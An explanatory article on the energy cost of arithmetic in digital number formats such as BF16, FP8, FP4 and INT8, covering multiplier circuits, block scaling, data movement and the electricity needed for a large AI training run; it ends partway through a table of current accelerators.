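# Energy per operation in digital number formats and analog in-memory computing, and what it implies for AI training compute

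## Operations, joules and dollars in a training run

Energy per operation is the electrical energy a computer uses for one multiplication or addition. The amount is too small to notice in most software, but training a large AI model consists almost entirely of these operations. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a recent frontier training run requires around 10²⁶ of them. At one trillionth of a joule each, they would use about 28 gigawatt-hours.

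The energy per operation depends on the kind of hardware and on how many bits represent each number, since a circuit that multiplies short numbers is smaller than one that multiplies long ones. Nearly all training today runs on digital chips, which do arithmetic with logic gates. Analog in-memory computing instead stores a model's numbers as the electrical conductances of memory cells and multiplies by applying voltages that drive currents through the cells. Reducing the energy per operation on either kind of hardware could change both the largest training run that a given power supply can support and the cost of a run of a given size.

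### Units of work and energy

An operation is one multiplication or one addition. An operation on floating-point numbers, which are the computer's version of scientific notation, is usually called a FLOP. A FLOP count is the total number of these operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Chip makers usually write the rate as "FLOPS", which is easy to mistake for the plural of FLOP.

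Neural networks do most of their arithmetic in matrix multiplications, whose basic step, the multiply-accumulate (MAC), multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. A MAC counts as two operations, so the energy per MAC is twice the energy per operation for the same circuit. The register that holds the running sum, the accumulator, usually has more bits than the numbers being multiplied, because rounding errors would otherwise build up over thousands of additions.

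A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is one joule per second, so power multiplied by time gives energy. Electricity bills use watt-hours. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 3.6 × 10¹² joules. Dividing a chip's operations per second by its power in watts gives its efficiency in operations per joule. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) applies this measure to digital chips. The inverse is energy per operation, so a chip that performs 10¹² operations per joule uses one picojoule, a trillionth of a joule, for each operation.

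### The anatomy of a number format

A number format is a rule by which a fixed number of bits stands for a number. Integer formats such as INT8 space their values evenly. Floating-point formats divide their bits into a sign *s*, an exponent *e* and a mantissa *m*, and the value is

(−1)^s × 1.m × 2^(e − bias)

The exponent sets the scale as a power of two, and the mantissa supplies the digits after an implied leading 1. The exponent field can hold only zero and positive integers, so the format uses a constant, called the bias, to represent negative powers too. As an exception to the formula, the lowest exponent code drops the leading 1 so that the format can represent zero and values close to it.

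The number 3 is 1.5 × 2¹, or 1.1 × 2¹ with the mantissa in binary. The table shows the bits of 3 in four formats, each format's largest finite value, and the closest value to π that the format can represent.

| Format | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Bias | Largest value | Nearest to π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0 | 10000000 | 1, then 22 zeros | 127 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.1415927 |
| BF16 | 0 | 10000000 | 1000000 | 127 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.140625 |
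| FP8 (E4M3) | 0 | 1000 | 100 | 7 | 448 | 3.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

*Golden Ruler* (Vasilev, 2026), a catalog of number formats, uses 3 as a check value because BF16, FP8 and FP4 all represent it exactly. For 3, the exponent field holds 128 in FP32 and BF16, 8 in FP8 and 2 in FP4, and subtracting the bias leaves 1 in each format. Most numbers need rounding, and the last column shows how coarse the rounding becomes.

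A format's exponent bits determine its range, and its mantissa bits determine its precision. BF16 has the same eight exponent bits as FP32 but 16 fewer mantissa bits, so it covers almost the same range with only two to three decimal digits of precision. Balancing range and precision is harder with only eight bits, so *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposes two versions. It recommends E4M3, with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, for a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. For gradients, which training uses to correct the model, it recommends E5M2, which has one fewer mantissa bit but can represent values up to 57,344.

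Four bits give FP4 only 16 possible codes. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists the magnitudes they encode as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Values in a real network span a much wider range, so 4-bit formats use block scaling, in which a small group of numbers shares one scale factor. MXFP4 stores an 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers, which adds a quarter of a bit per number. NVFP4 stores one for every 16 numbers, which adds half a bit per number, plus one more scale for the whole matrix.

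### How many operations training takes

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every input, a simple rule gives the size of a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, most of them weights in large matrices. Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up the training text. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, derives the factor of six from three matrix multiplications of equal size.

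Suppose one layer's weights form a P × M matrix W, and a matrix A holds the activations for N tokens, one row per token.

- In the forward pass the layer computes C = AW. The result has N × M entries, each of which takes P MACs, for a total of 2NPM operations.
- Training then measures the model's error as a single number, the loss L, and works backward from it. Earlier layers need to know how the loss depends on the activations they produced, which is ∂L/∂A = (∂L/∂C)Wᵀ. That is another 2NPM operations.
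- The weight gradient, ∂L/∂W = Aᵀ(∂L/∂C), says how each weight in this layer should change. It also takes 2NPM operations.

The three multiplications total 6NPM operations, or six per weight for each token, since the layer has P × M weights. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI development, checked this by counting the operations in a simple linear network. The backward pass took twice as many operations as the forward pass in every layer except the first, where the two were equal because no earlier layer needs the activation gradient. Treating the three multiplications separately matters for energy because each may tolerate a different number format or suit different hardware.

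The rule is an approximation that ignores attention, the step in which a language model compares every token with the others in its context. How To Scale Your Model estimates the ratio of attention computation to all other computation as about T/(8D), for a context of T tokens and a model of width D. When T and D are both 8,192, attention adds one eighth to the computation. At that width, it equals the rest only when the context reaches about 64,000 tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many parallel blocks, the parameter count should include only the parameters each token uses.

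NVIDIA's NVFP4 paper reports training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, for which the rule gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The worked examples use a much larger reference run of 10²⁷ operations. A dense model with 2 trillion parameters would reach that total after about 83 trillion tokens. The reference run is ten times Ostrovsky's round figure for recent frontier training and roughly three times the 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI lists for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

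None of these counts depends on the number format. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. A run of 10²⁷ FP4 operations therefore officially counts as the same size as a run of 10²⁷ BF16 operations, even if it uses much less electricity.

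### From operations to electricity

One identity connects the size of a run to the energy that the data center takes from the grid:

facility energy = operations ÷ (rated operations per joule × utilization) × facility overhead

Rated operations per joule depends on both the chip and the number format. Utilization is the number of useful operations a chip performs in training divided by the number it could perform in the same time at its rated peak. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Some training setups also repeat part of the forward pass to save memory, which uses energy but doesn't count as useful work. Facility overhead is total data center power divided by the power of the AI chips alone, so it includes cooling, networking and the rest of each server.

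The reference chip is NVIDIA's H100, introduced in 2022. NVIDIA lists a maximum power of 700 watts and a BF16 rate of 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s, but that rate assumes a sparse mode in which the chip skips zeros. Ordinary dense multiplication runs at half that rate, 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Dividing the dense rate by 700 watts gives 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, or about 0.7 picojoules per FLOP, the same 16-bit baseline that Ho and colleagues use.

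At this rated peak, 10²⁷ operations take 7.1 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 200 GWh. At 40% utilization, the chips must run 2.5 times as long and use about 490 GWh. Epoch AI estimates that chips account for roughly 40% of a large AI data center's power, so the whole facility would use about 2.5 times as much, or 1.2 terawatt-hours (TWh). That electricity would cost about $120 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A 100-day run would draw roughly 500 megawatts on average.

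Counting chips gives the same answer. An H100 at 40% utilization performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs around 290,000 chips. At 700 watts each, they draw about 205 megawatts, and the overhead brings the site to just over 500 megawatts. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3's training drew 110 megawatts.

The calculation assumes that every chip draws its full rated power for the whole run. Epoch AI assumes the same when it estimates the power needs of the world's AI chips, but cautions that rated power is a maximum and actual draw varies with the workload. If the chips averaged 80% of their rating and the overhead ratio stayed the same, the total would fall to about 1 TWh. The calculation also covers only the final training run. According to Ostrovsky, companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned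 models as on that run.

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation largely displaced the H100 during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which still measures the world's AI computing capacity in H100 equivalents. The reference run also uses the H100 as a fixed unit. A forecast of what a developer would pay for 10²⁷ operations today would have to start from newer hardware.

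Arithmetic that uses less energy raises the rated operations per joule in the identity. The H100's rated FP8 speed is twice its BF16 speed within the same 700 watts, so the reference run would need about 0.6 TWh in FP8 if utilization held. On NVIDIA's newer chips, FP4 multiplication runs at four times the BF16 rate (GB200) and six times (GB300), according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. Epoch AI finds that over ten years, lower-precision formats cut the power needed for a given amount of training compute by a factor of eight, and more efficient hardware cut it by a factor of twelve. Longer runs cut power by a further factor of four, but only by spreading the same energy use over more days.

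The arithmetic does not show which format a large model can train in without losing quality, how much of a format's rated advantage remains after data movement and cooling, or whether analog arrays could do the same work for less. It also does not show how far operations per joule can rise. For digital chips working on 4-bit numbers, Ho and colleagues estimate a limit of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five in either direction.

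## What one multiplication costs in each number format

Switching from BF16 to FP8 halves the H100's rated energy per operation, but halving the bits in each number shrinks the multiplier circuit by much more than half. The energy of a multiply-accumulate (MAC) also depends on the circuits that add up the products, which shrink by less, and on the extra circuits that low-bit formats need for their scale factors.

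### Multipliers and adders

A digital circuit uses energy mainly when its wires switch between 0 and 1, since each switch charges or discharges a small capacitance. *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the energy of arithmetic circuits by multiplying the number of gates of each type by the energy of one switch and by how often the gates switch. If the switching rates are similar, a circuit with four times as many gates uses about four times the energy.

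Binary multiplication works like long multiplication on paper. To multiply 11 by 13, or 1011 by 1101 in binary, the circuit forms one row for each bit of 13:

| Bit of 13 | Row | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ones) | 1011 | 11 |
| 0 (twos) | 00000 | 0 |
| 1 (fours) | 101100 | 44 |
| 1 (eights) | 1011000 | 88 |

The rows add up to 143. Each row has four bits, not counting the zeros that come from shifting, and each bit is the product of one bit from each number, which one AND gate can compute. A 4-bit multiplier therefore needs 16 AND gates and, in the simplest layout, 12 one-bit adders to sum the rows. An 8-bit multiplier forms eight rows of eight bits, which takes 64 AND gates and 56 one-bit adders. Doubling the width multiplies the number of gates by slightly more than four. Commercial designs merge some of the rows and arrange the adders to work faster, but the gate count, and with it the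 energy, still grows roughly with the square of the width.

Adding two numbers takes only one one-bit adder per column, so an 8-bit adder is about twice the size of a 4-bit one.

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit multiplies their mantissas, adds their exponents and combines their signs. Only the mantissas need a full multiplier, which is one bit wider than the stored mantissa because of the implied leading 1. The square law therefore applies only to the mantissa width. The table includes FP16, an older 16-bit format with five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits.

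| Format | Bits multiplied | Partial products |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 |
| INT8 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 |
| INT4 | 4 | 16 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 3 | 9 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 4 |

A BF16 multiplier forms 16 times as many partial products as an FP4 multiplier. The ratio is the same for integers, where a 16-bit multiplier forms 256 partial products and a 4-bit one forms 16. If multipliers accounted for all the energy used, 4-bit arithmetic would use about a sixteenth as much as 16-bit arithmetic.

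Floating-point addition takes more steps than integer addition. To add 3 and 0.375, which are 1.1 × 2¹ and 1.1 × 2⁻² with the mantissas in binary, the circuit compares the exponents, finds a difference of three, and shifts the smaller number's mantissa three places to the right to get 0.0011 × 2¹. This step is called alignment. Adding the mantissas gives 1.1011 × 2¹, or 3.375. When the sum of the mantissas reaches 2 or falls below 1, the circuit must also shift the result and adjust its exponent, which is called normalization. Both steps need a circuit that can shift by any distance. For n-bit numbers, such a shifter has about log₂ n stages with n switches in each, so it can easily be larger than the adder.

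### Energy per MAC at 45 nanometers

Energy figures for arithmetic often come from a list that Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, presented in 2014. Sze, who works on energy-efficient hardware at MIT, reproduces it in her slides. The values are approximate and describe single circuits on a 45-nanometer process, a manufacturing technology from the late 2000s. The last two columns below add the multiplication and addition energies to give the energy per MAC, first with an accumulator in the same format and then with a 32-bit accumulator.

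| Format | Multiply (pJ) | Add (pJ) | MAC, same-format accumulator (pJ) | MAC, 32-bit accumulator (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| INT32 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| FP16 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| FP32 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

An FP16 MAC with an FP32 accumulator therefore costs 1 pJ per FLOP.

The integer multipliers follow the square law closely. Going from 8 to 32 bits should multiply the energy by 16, and in Horowitz's figures the increase is a factor of 15.5. Both multipliers use about 0.003 pJ per partial product. The integer adders roughly follow the linear rule, using 3.3 times the energy at four times the width.

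Floating-point multiplication follows the square of the width less closely. If its energy grew with the square of the mantissa width, going from FP16 to FP32 would multiply it by 4.8, but the actual factor is 3.4. At 0.003 pJ per partial product, the mantissa multipliers would use only about 0.4 pJ in FP16 and 1.7 pJ in FP32. The remaining 0.7 and 2.0 pJ probably go mostly to handling exponents, normalization and rounding, whose energy does not grow with the square of the width. This would also explain why an FP32 multiplication uses more energy than an INT32 one, despite forming only slightly more than half as many partial products.

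Shorter numbers save proportionally less energy in a whole multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) than in the multiplication alone. With 32-bit accumulators, an INT32 MAC uses 10.7 times as much energy as an INT8 MAC, compared with 15.5 times for the multiplication alone. An FP32 MAC uses only 2.3 times as much as an FP16 MAC. The accumulator cannot shrink in proportion to its inputs. The product of two 8-bit integers can take 16 bits, and a sum of 4,096 such products can take 28. With 4-bit integers, the sum still needs up to 20 bits, so halving the input width shortens the accumulator by less than a third.

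Horowitz's list has no 4-bit or 16-bit integer multiplication, but by the square law they should take about 0.05 and 0.8 pJ. Adding 0.1 pJ for a 32-bit accumulator brings the MACs to 0.15 and 0.9 pJ, so the 4-bit MAC uses one-sixth the energy of the 16-bit one, not counting any energy for scale factors.

Horowitz's absolute values are out of date. At its rated peak, the whole H100 chip uses about 1.4 pJ per BF16 MAC, which is less than his 2.0 pJ for the arithmetic alone in an FP16 MAC. The ratios between formats are more useful today, although they also depend on the manufacturing process and circuit design.

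### Integers and floating point at equal width

At the same number of bits, a floating-point format needs a smaller multiplier than an integer format but a more complicated adder. Chen and colleagues modeled a matrix-multiplication unit to compare MXFP8, in which 32 E4M3 numbers share a scale factor, with its integer equivalent, MXINT8, and NVFP4 with its integer equivalent, NVINT4. The unit multiplies a whole block at once, using one multiplier for each pair of numbers (32 pairs in the MX formats, 16 in the NV formats), and sums the products in a tree of adders.

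The model has formulas for the number of gates in each part. Applying them to the four formats gives these approximate counts per multiplier, with the unit's relative energy in the last row:

| Part | MXFP8 | MXINT8 | NVFP4 | NVINT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 16 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| Exponent circuits | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Adder | 24 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Alignment shifter | 110 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
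| Normalization (shared) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Relative energy | 1 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.34 |

The counts mix different kinds of gates, so a column's total does not give the energy, but they do show why integers use less energy. An E4M3 multiplier has a quarter of the partial products of an INT8 multiplier, but its products can differ enormously in magnitude, and the circuit must align them before adding them. Full alignment would take 38 bits by the paper's formula, but the model caps the width at 24. Integers within a block need no alignment because they all have the same spacing. Overall, the integer units use 37% less energy at 8 bits and 38% less at 4 bits.

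The energy figures include the FP32 accumulator and the circuit that applies the scale factors, whose energy is divided among the multipliers in the block. This shared energy helps explain why halving the number of bits reduces energy by only 45% in floating point and 46% with integers, although the number of partial products falls by 75% in both cases. The 4-bit formats also have smaller blocks, so the shared energy is divided among 16 products instead of 32.

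Chen and colleagues calculated these results from the energy of each gate in one of chip manufacturer TSMC's libraries for FinFETs, the type of transistor that replaced flat ones on newer processes. They did not lay out a circuit, and their model has no registers, wiring or clock. It also assumes every gate switches equally often. If real data made the alignment shifters switch less often than the multipliers, the advantage of integers would shrink.

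The ratio of INT4 to INT8 MAC energy seems to have hardly changed since Horowitz's 45-nanometer list. With 32-bit accumulators, the INT4 MAC extrapolated from that list used 50% as much energy as the INT8 MAC, and in the FinFET model the figure is 54%. The gap between floating point and integers looks wider than it was at 45 nanometers. Horowitz's FP32 MAC used 1.4 times as much energy as the INT32 MAC, while Chen and colleagues find a factor of 1.6 at both 8 and 4 bits. This may have nothing to do with the manufacturing process, because the two comparisons also use different formats.

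The choice between integers and floating point also depends on how accurately each can represent a model's values, especially when a few are much larger than the rest.

### Accumulators and scale factors

Block scaling adds work to every MAC, but a circuit can do most of that work once per block. Suppose a block of weights wᵢ has the scale factor s_w and a block of activations aᵢ has the scale factor s_a. Their contribution to the running sum is

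Σ (s_w wᵢ)(s_a aᵢ) = s_w s_a Σ wᵢaᵢ

The circuit can compute the sum on the right with short numbers, multiply it by the two scale factors, and add the result to the accumulator. The scale factors then require two multiplications per block, however many numbers the block contains.

Horowitz's figures give a rough idea of how much this order matters. Doubling every FP4 value produces integers no larger than 12, so a 4-bit multiplier at about 0.05 pJ can handle them. The sum of 16 products fits easily in a 16-bit adder, which costs 0.05 pJ per addition. For one NVFP4 block, the costs are:

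- 16 multiplications, 0.8 pJ
- 16 short additions, 0.8 pJ
- two multiplications for the scale factors, 2.2 pJ at the FP16 price
- one FP32 addition to the accumulator, 0.9 pJ

The total is 4.7 pJ, or about 0.29 pJ per MAC, and the scale factors and accumulator use two thirds of it. Each MAC still uses about one seventh of the 2.0 pJ that an FP16 MAC needs. If the circuit instead scaled each product separately and added each one in FP32, it would use about 2.1 pJ per MAC, which would eliminate the saving over FP16.

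The energy also depends on the format of the scale factor. MXFP4's scale factors are powers of two, so applying them only requires adding exponents. Chen and colleagues count this as two 8-bit integer additions, which would use 0.06 pJ per block according to Horowitz's list. NVFP4's scale factors are E4M3 numbers, which fit the data more closely but require the two floating-point multiplications.

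A circuit design from MIT shows what happens when scaling comes before the sum. Cook, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types*, designed an NVFP4 block that multiplies 16 weights by 16 activations in parallel. They generated its gates with synthesis software for a 28-nanometer process. The block works in five steps:

1. A lookup table converts each 4-bit code into a short fixed-point number.
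2. Sixteen multipliers form the products, which the circuit stores in FP16.
3. A separate multiplier combines the two scale factors.
4. The circuit multiplies each of the 16 products by the combined scale factor and produces FP32 results.
5. It adds these results to a running sum in FP32.

In simulation at 524 MHz, the block draws 11.27 milliwatts and performs 16.77 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, or 16 MACs per clock cycle. It therefore uses 0.67 pJ per operation, or 1.34 pJ per MAC. The sixteen FP32 scalings and the FP32 additions probably use most of this energy, since the decoded FP4 numbers are only a few bits long. Scaling the sum once would remove 15 of the 16 scaling multiplications. The design is a baseline for testing a new format, so its energy may not be the lowest that NVFP4 arithmetic can reach at 28 nanometers.

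Both sets of figures exclude the energy used for quantization, the step that finds the largest value in each block, chooses a scale factor and rounds the numbers. Training has to repeat this step constantly because activations and gradients keep changing. The step adds little energy per MAC in a large matrix multiplication, because the multiplication uses each quantized number in thousands of MACs.

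### Circuits shared between formats

A training chip has to support several formats because some steps need more precision than others. Separate circuits for each format would use the least energy per operation, but much of the chip would sit idle. Designers therefore share circuits between formats, so a 4-bit multiplication often runs on a larger circuit than it needs.

*MixFP4* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models a slice of a tensor core, the part of an NVIDIA chip that multiplies matrices. The slice performs 4 MACs per cycle in BF16, 8 in FP8 or 16 in FP4. It has 16 multipliers: four for 16-bit numbers, four for FP8 and eight for FP4. The full FP4 rate requires all 16, so half of the FP4 products come from multipliers built for wider formats. The 16-bit multipliers handle 11-bit mantissas to support FP16 as well as BF16, so they have 121 partial products where FP4 needs four. Energy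 use grows by less than this ratio because the unused gates have constant inputs and do not switch, but they still leak some current and lengthen the wires.

By the square law, the eight FP4 multipliers contain only about 6% of the partial products in the slice, so improving them adds little area or power. Zou and colleagues gave each one an extra mantissa bit, which raises its partial products from four to nine and lets it handle a second, integer-like 4-bit format. In their synthesis for TSMC's 28-nanometer process at 1 GHz, the change added 3.1% to the slice's area and 1.5% to its power.

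Cook and colleagues made a similar change to their NVFP4 block, allowing it to switch between FP4 and INT4. The energy per operation rose by 34%, mainly because the block needed an extra floating-point multiplier to bring the two formats to the same scale. They also started with a minimal circuit for a single format, while Zou and colleagues started with a slice that already supported 16-bit and 8-bit numbers.

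Integer multipliers are easier to share. An 8-bit number b equals 16 times its upper four bits plus its lower four bits, so

a × b = 16 × (a × b_upper) + a × b_lower

Two multipliers that each take one 8-bit and one 4-bit input can together multiply either one pair of 8-bit numbers or two pairs of 4-bit numbers. In 4-bit mode, each forms 32 partial products, whereas a dedicated 4-bit multiplier would form 16. Floating-point multipliers are harder to split this way because each product also needs its own exponent. In Chen and colleagues' model, a unit that supports both MXINT8 and NVINT4 uses 25% less energy and 34% less area than one that supports MXFP8 and NVFP4.

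### Which figures can be compared

In *The AetherFloat Family*, Morisaki (2026), an independent researcher, synthesized an FP8 (E4M3) MAC as a baseline for a new 8-bit format and estimated its power at 84.6 microwatts. The paper does not give the clock rate needed to convert this to energy per MAC. The energy would be 0.85 pJ per MAC at 100 MHz and 0.21 pJ at 412 MHz, the fastest rate that the circuit's longest signal path would allow.

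The comparison within the paper is more informative. The new format has no implied leading 1, so its multiplier takes 3-bit inputs instead of 4-bit ones and forms 9 partial products instead of 16. This is 44% fewer partial products, but the whole MAC uses only 22% less power. The smaller multiplier must account for only part of that saving, because the format also scales by powers of four, which simplifies the alignment shifter.

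| Source | Process and clock | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | FinFET gate energies, no clock | Multipliers, adders, scaling, FP32 accumulator; no registers or wiring | Relative energy: MXFP8 1, MXINT8 0.63, NVFP4 0.55, NVINT4 0.34 |
| Cook and colleagues | 28 nm, 524 MHz | Decoding, multiplication, scaling of every product, FP32 accumulation | NVFP4: 1.34 pJ per MAC |
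| Morisaki | 130 nm, clock not given | E4M3 MAC without encoding, decoding or block scaling | FP8: 84.6 microwatts |
| Zou and colleagues | 28 nm, 1 GHz | Tensor-core slice for BF16, FP8 and FP4 | Second 4-bit format: 1.5% more power |

All of these figures come from simulated or modeled circuits, not measurements of finished chips. Energy ratios are meaningful only within a study, where the circuits share a manufacturing process and a method. Cook and colleagues' NVFP4 energy cannot be compared with an FP8 energy derived from Morisaki's power figure, because the manufacturing processes are several generations apart and only one of the circuits includes scaling. Cook and colleagues' result also cannot convert Chen and colleagues' ratios into joules, because the two NVFP4 designs apply the scale factors at different points.

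Even a comparison with a finished product can mislead. Cook and colleagues' FP4 circuit uses 0.67 pJ per operation, almost exactly what the entire H100 uses per BF16 operation at its rated peak. The H100's much newer manufacturing process offsets the energy advantage of the shorter format.

### Weights that need no multiplier

If every weight is a power of two, multiplying by a weight becomes a shift. Multiplying a binary number by 8, for example, moves its bits three places to the left. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (Wee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) counts gates and finds that a multiplier's circuitry grows with the product of the two input widths, while a shifter's grows with their sum. For 4-bit weights and activations, the paper estimates that a shifter needs 38% as much circuitry as a multiplier.

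They also cite a synthesis study on Samsung's 5-nanometer process, at 250 MHz, which compared complete MACs with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The power-of-two version, which has no multiplier, used 0.42 times the energy of the integer version. The saving was not larger because the circuit still had to shift and accumulate.

The main drawback is coarse rounding. Neighboring powers of two differ by a factor of two, so rounding can change a weight by up to 41%. Wee and colleagues reduce the worst case to 19% by adding values halfway between the powers of two on a logarithmic scale. These values require multiplication by √2, which the circuit approximates as 1.5 by adding a number to half of itself. They estimate that the extra adder increases the amount of circuitry from 0.38 to about 0.5 times that of a 4-bit multiplier. They apply the method to already trained models and keep the activations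 as ordinary integers.

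## From the arithmetic circuit to the data center

Arithmetic circuits use only a small part of the electricity in a training run. Ho and colleagues estimate that one 16-bit floating-point operation in a modern chip takes about 0.15 pJ, while the whole H100 uses about 0.7 pJ per operation at its rated peak. The reference run uses about 4.4 pJ per operation, assuming 40% utilization and including the rest of the data center. A shorter number format can therefore save much energy only if it also cuts the energy used outside the arithmetic circuits.

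### The energy of moving a bit

Most of the other energy on a chip goes to moving numbers. The table gives Ho and colleagues' estimates of the energy needed to move a single bit, and the resulting energy for a 16-bit number. DRAM is the main memory, which sits on separate chips beside the processor.

| Step | Energy (pJ) | Equivalent in FP16 operations |
|---|---|---|
| One FP16 operation | 0.15 | 1 |
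| Moving one bit across a chip | 0.6 | 4 |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5 | 33 |
| Moving a 16-bit number across a chip | 9.6 | 64 |
| Reading a 16-bit number from DRAM | 80 | 530 |

These are round figures that vary with the hardware and the task, but the gaps between them are large enough to matter anyway.

Charging a wire takes ½CV² of energy, where C is its capacitance and V the voltage. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimeter, so at 0.65 volts a one-centimeter wire takes about 0.4 pJ. The capacitance per centimeter has barely changed as chips have shrunk, but smaller transistors need less energy to switch, so wires have taken a growing share of chip power. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study that attributed about half of switching power to wires, and they think wires probably account for most of it now.

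### Spreading the cost by reusing data

If a chip had to fetch two numbers from DRAM for every MAC, the choice of arithmetic circuit would hardly affect the total energy. Matrix multiplication uses each number many times, so the chip can reuse numbers it has already fetched.

Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 2 × 8,192³ operations, or 1.1 × 10¹². At 0.15 pJ each, the arithmetic uses 0.16 joules. Fetching two numbers from DRAM for every MAC would use 88 joules. If the chip read each input from DRAM once and wrote each result back once, DRAM traffic would use only 0.016 joules. But the three matrices take up about 400 megabytes, more than the on-chip memory of a chip like the H100 can hold.

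Real programs compute the result in square tiles. For a tile of t × t results, the chip reads t rows of the first matrix and t columns of the second, or 2 × t × 8,192 numbers. It then performs 2 × t² × 8,192 operations, so it gets t operations out of each number it reads. The DRAM energy per operation is

80 pJ ÷ t

which comes to 0.63 pJ for tiles 128 wide and 0.16 pJ for tiles 512 wide. At a width of 512, reading the data costs about as much as the arithmetic.

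The H100 needs at least this much reuse to run at full speed. It can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, according to NVIDIA, or about 1.7 × 10¹² 16-bit numbers. To reach 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, it must perform about 590 operations per number read. At 5 pJ per bit, reading memory at the full rate would draw about 134 watts, or 19% of the chip's rated power.

Likewise, if each number crosses the chip once for every 64 operations, on-chip movement adds 9.6 ÷ 64 = 0.15 pJ per operation. Arithmetic (0.15 pJ), on-chip movement (0.15 pJ) and DRAM (0.16 pJ) then total 0.46 pJ per operation.

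Halving the number of bits halves both movement terms, since the chip reads and moves just as many numbers, each half as long. For NVFP4, which needs 4.5 bits per number including scale factors, movement energy falls from 0.31 to about 0.09 pJ. If arithmetic energy falls to a sixth, as in the estimate for integer circuits at 45 nanometers, the total is 0.11 pJ, about a quarter of the 16-bit figure. The total falls almost in proportion to the number of bits because data movement now makes up more than three quarters of it.

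Supercomputer benchmarks show how much poor data reuse can increase a whole machine's energy use per operation. *Trends in Energy Estimates for Computing in AI/Machine Learning Accelerators* (Shankar and Reuther, 2022) compares two benchmarks that both require FP64 arithmetic. HPL solves a dense system of equations and reuses data heavily, while HPCG solves a sparse one and spends much of its time waiting for memory. The machines performed 13 to 193 times as many operations per second on HPL as on HPCG, so HPCG used far more energy per operation in the same number format.

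Control circuits also add to the energy per operation. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and performs about 540,000 dense FP16 operations per clock cycle, or one for every 148,000 transistors. Ho and colleagues assume that at least a third of the transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic. A third is about 49,000 transistors per operation, ten times their estimate for a simple 16-bit integer multiplier.

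### Accelerators from 2012 to 2022

Shankar and Reuther also surveyed 28 AI accelerators and GPUs, including most of the major data center products of the decade. They divided each chip's or card's power by its peak rate in each format it supports. The result is a rated energy per operation, which includes on-chip data movement and control but assumes the chip never waits for data. The table shows the lowest and highest values.

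| Format | Lowest (pJ per operation) | Highest (pJ per operation) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT4 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| INT8 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 25 |
| FP16/BF16 | 0.80 | 21 | 27 |
| FP32 | 4.8 | 63 | 13 |
| FP64 | 11 | 190 | 17 |

The best INT8 figure is lower than the best INT4 figure, even though a 4-bit multiplier is much smaller than an 8-bit one. Each row covers only the chips that offer that format, so the chip with the best INT8 figure may not support INT4, and the best chip that does may be less efficient overall. The two figures do not imply that any single chip uses more energy for INT4 than for INT8.

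The same problem affects every comparison between rows. The best FP64 figure is 14 times the best FP16 figure, but this ratio reflects differences in design, manufacturing and date as well as precision. Shankar and Reuther found that efficiency varied more between architectures in a single year than between manufacturing technologies over the decade. Comparing formats on the same chip shows the effect of precision more clearly.

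### Current accelerators by format

The next table gives each chip's maximum rated power and its rated peak speeds for dense multiplication, in units of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The H100 figures are half the sparse-mode figures on NVIDIA's datasheet. The Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra figures are NVIDIA's rack totals divided by the rack's 72 chips, with sparse-mode totals also halved.

| Chip | Power (W) | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | INT8 |
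|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 1.98 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 1,200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 1,400 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 0.17 |
| Rubin | 1,800–2,300 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 0.25 |

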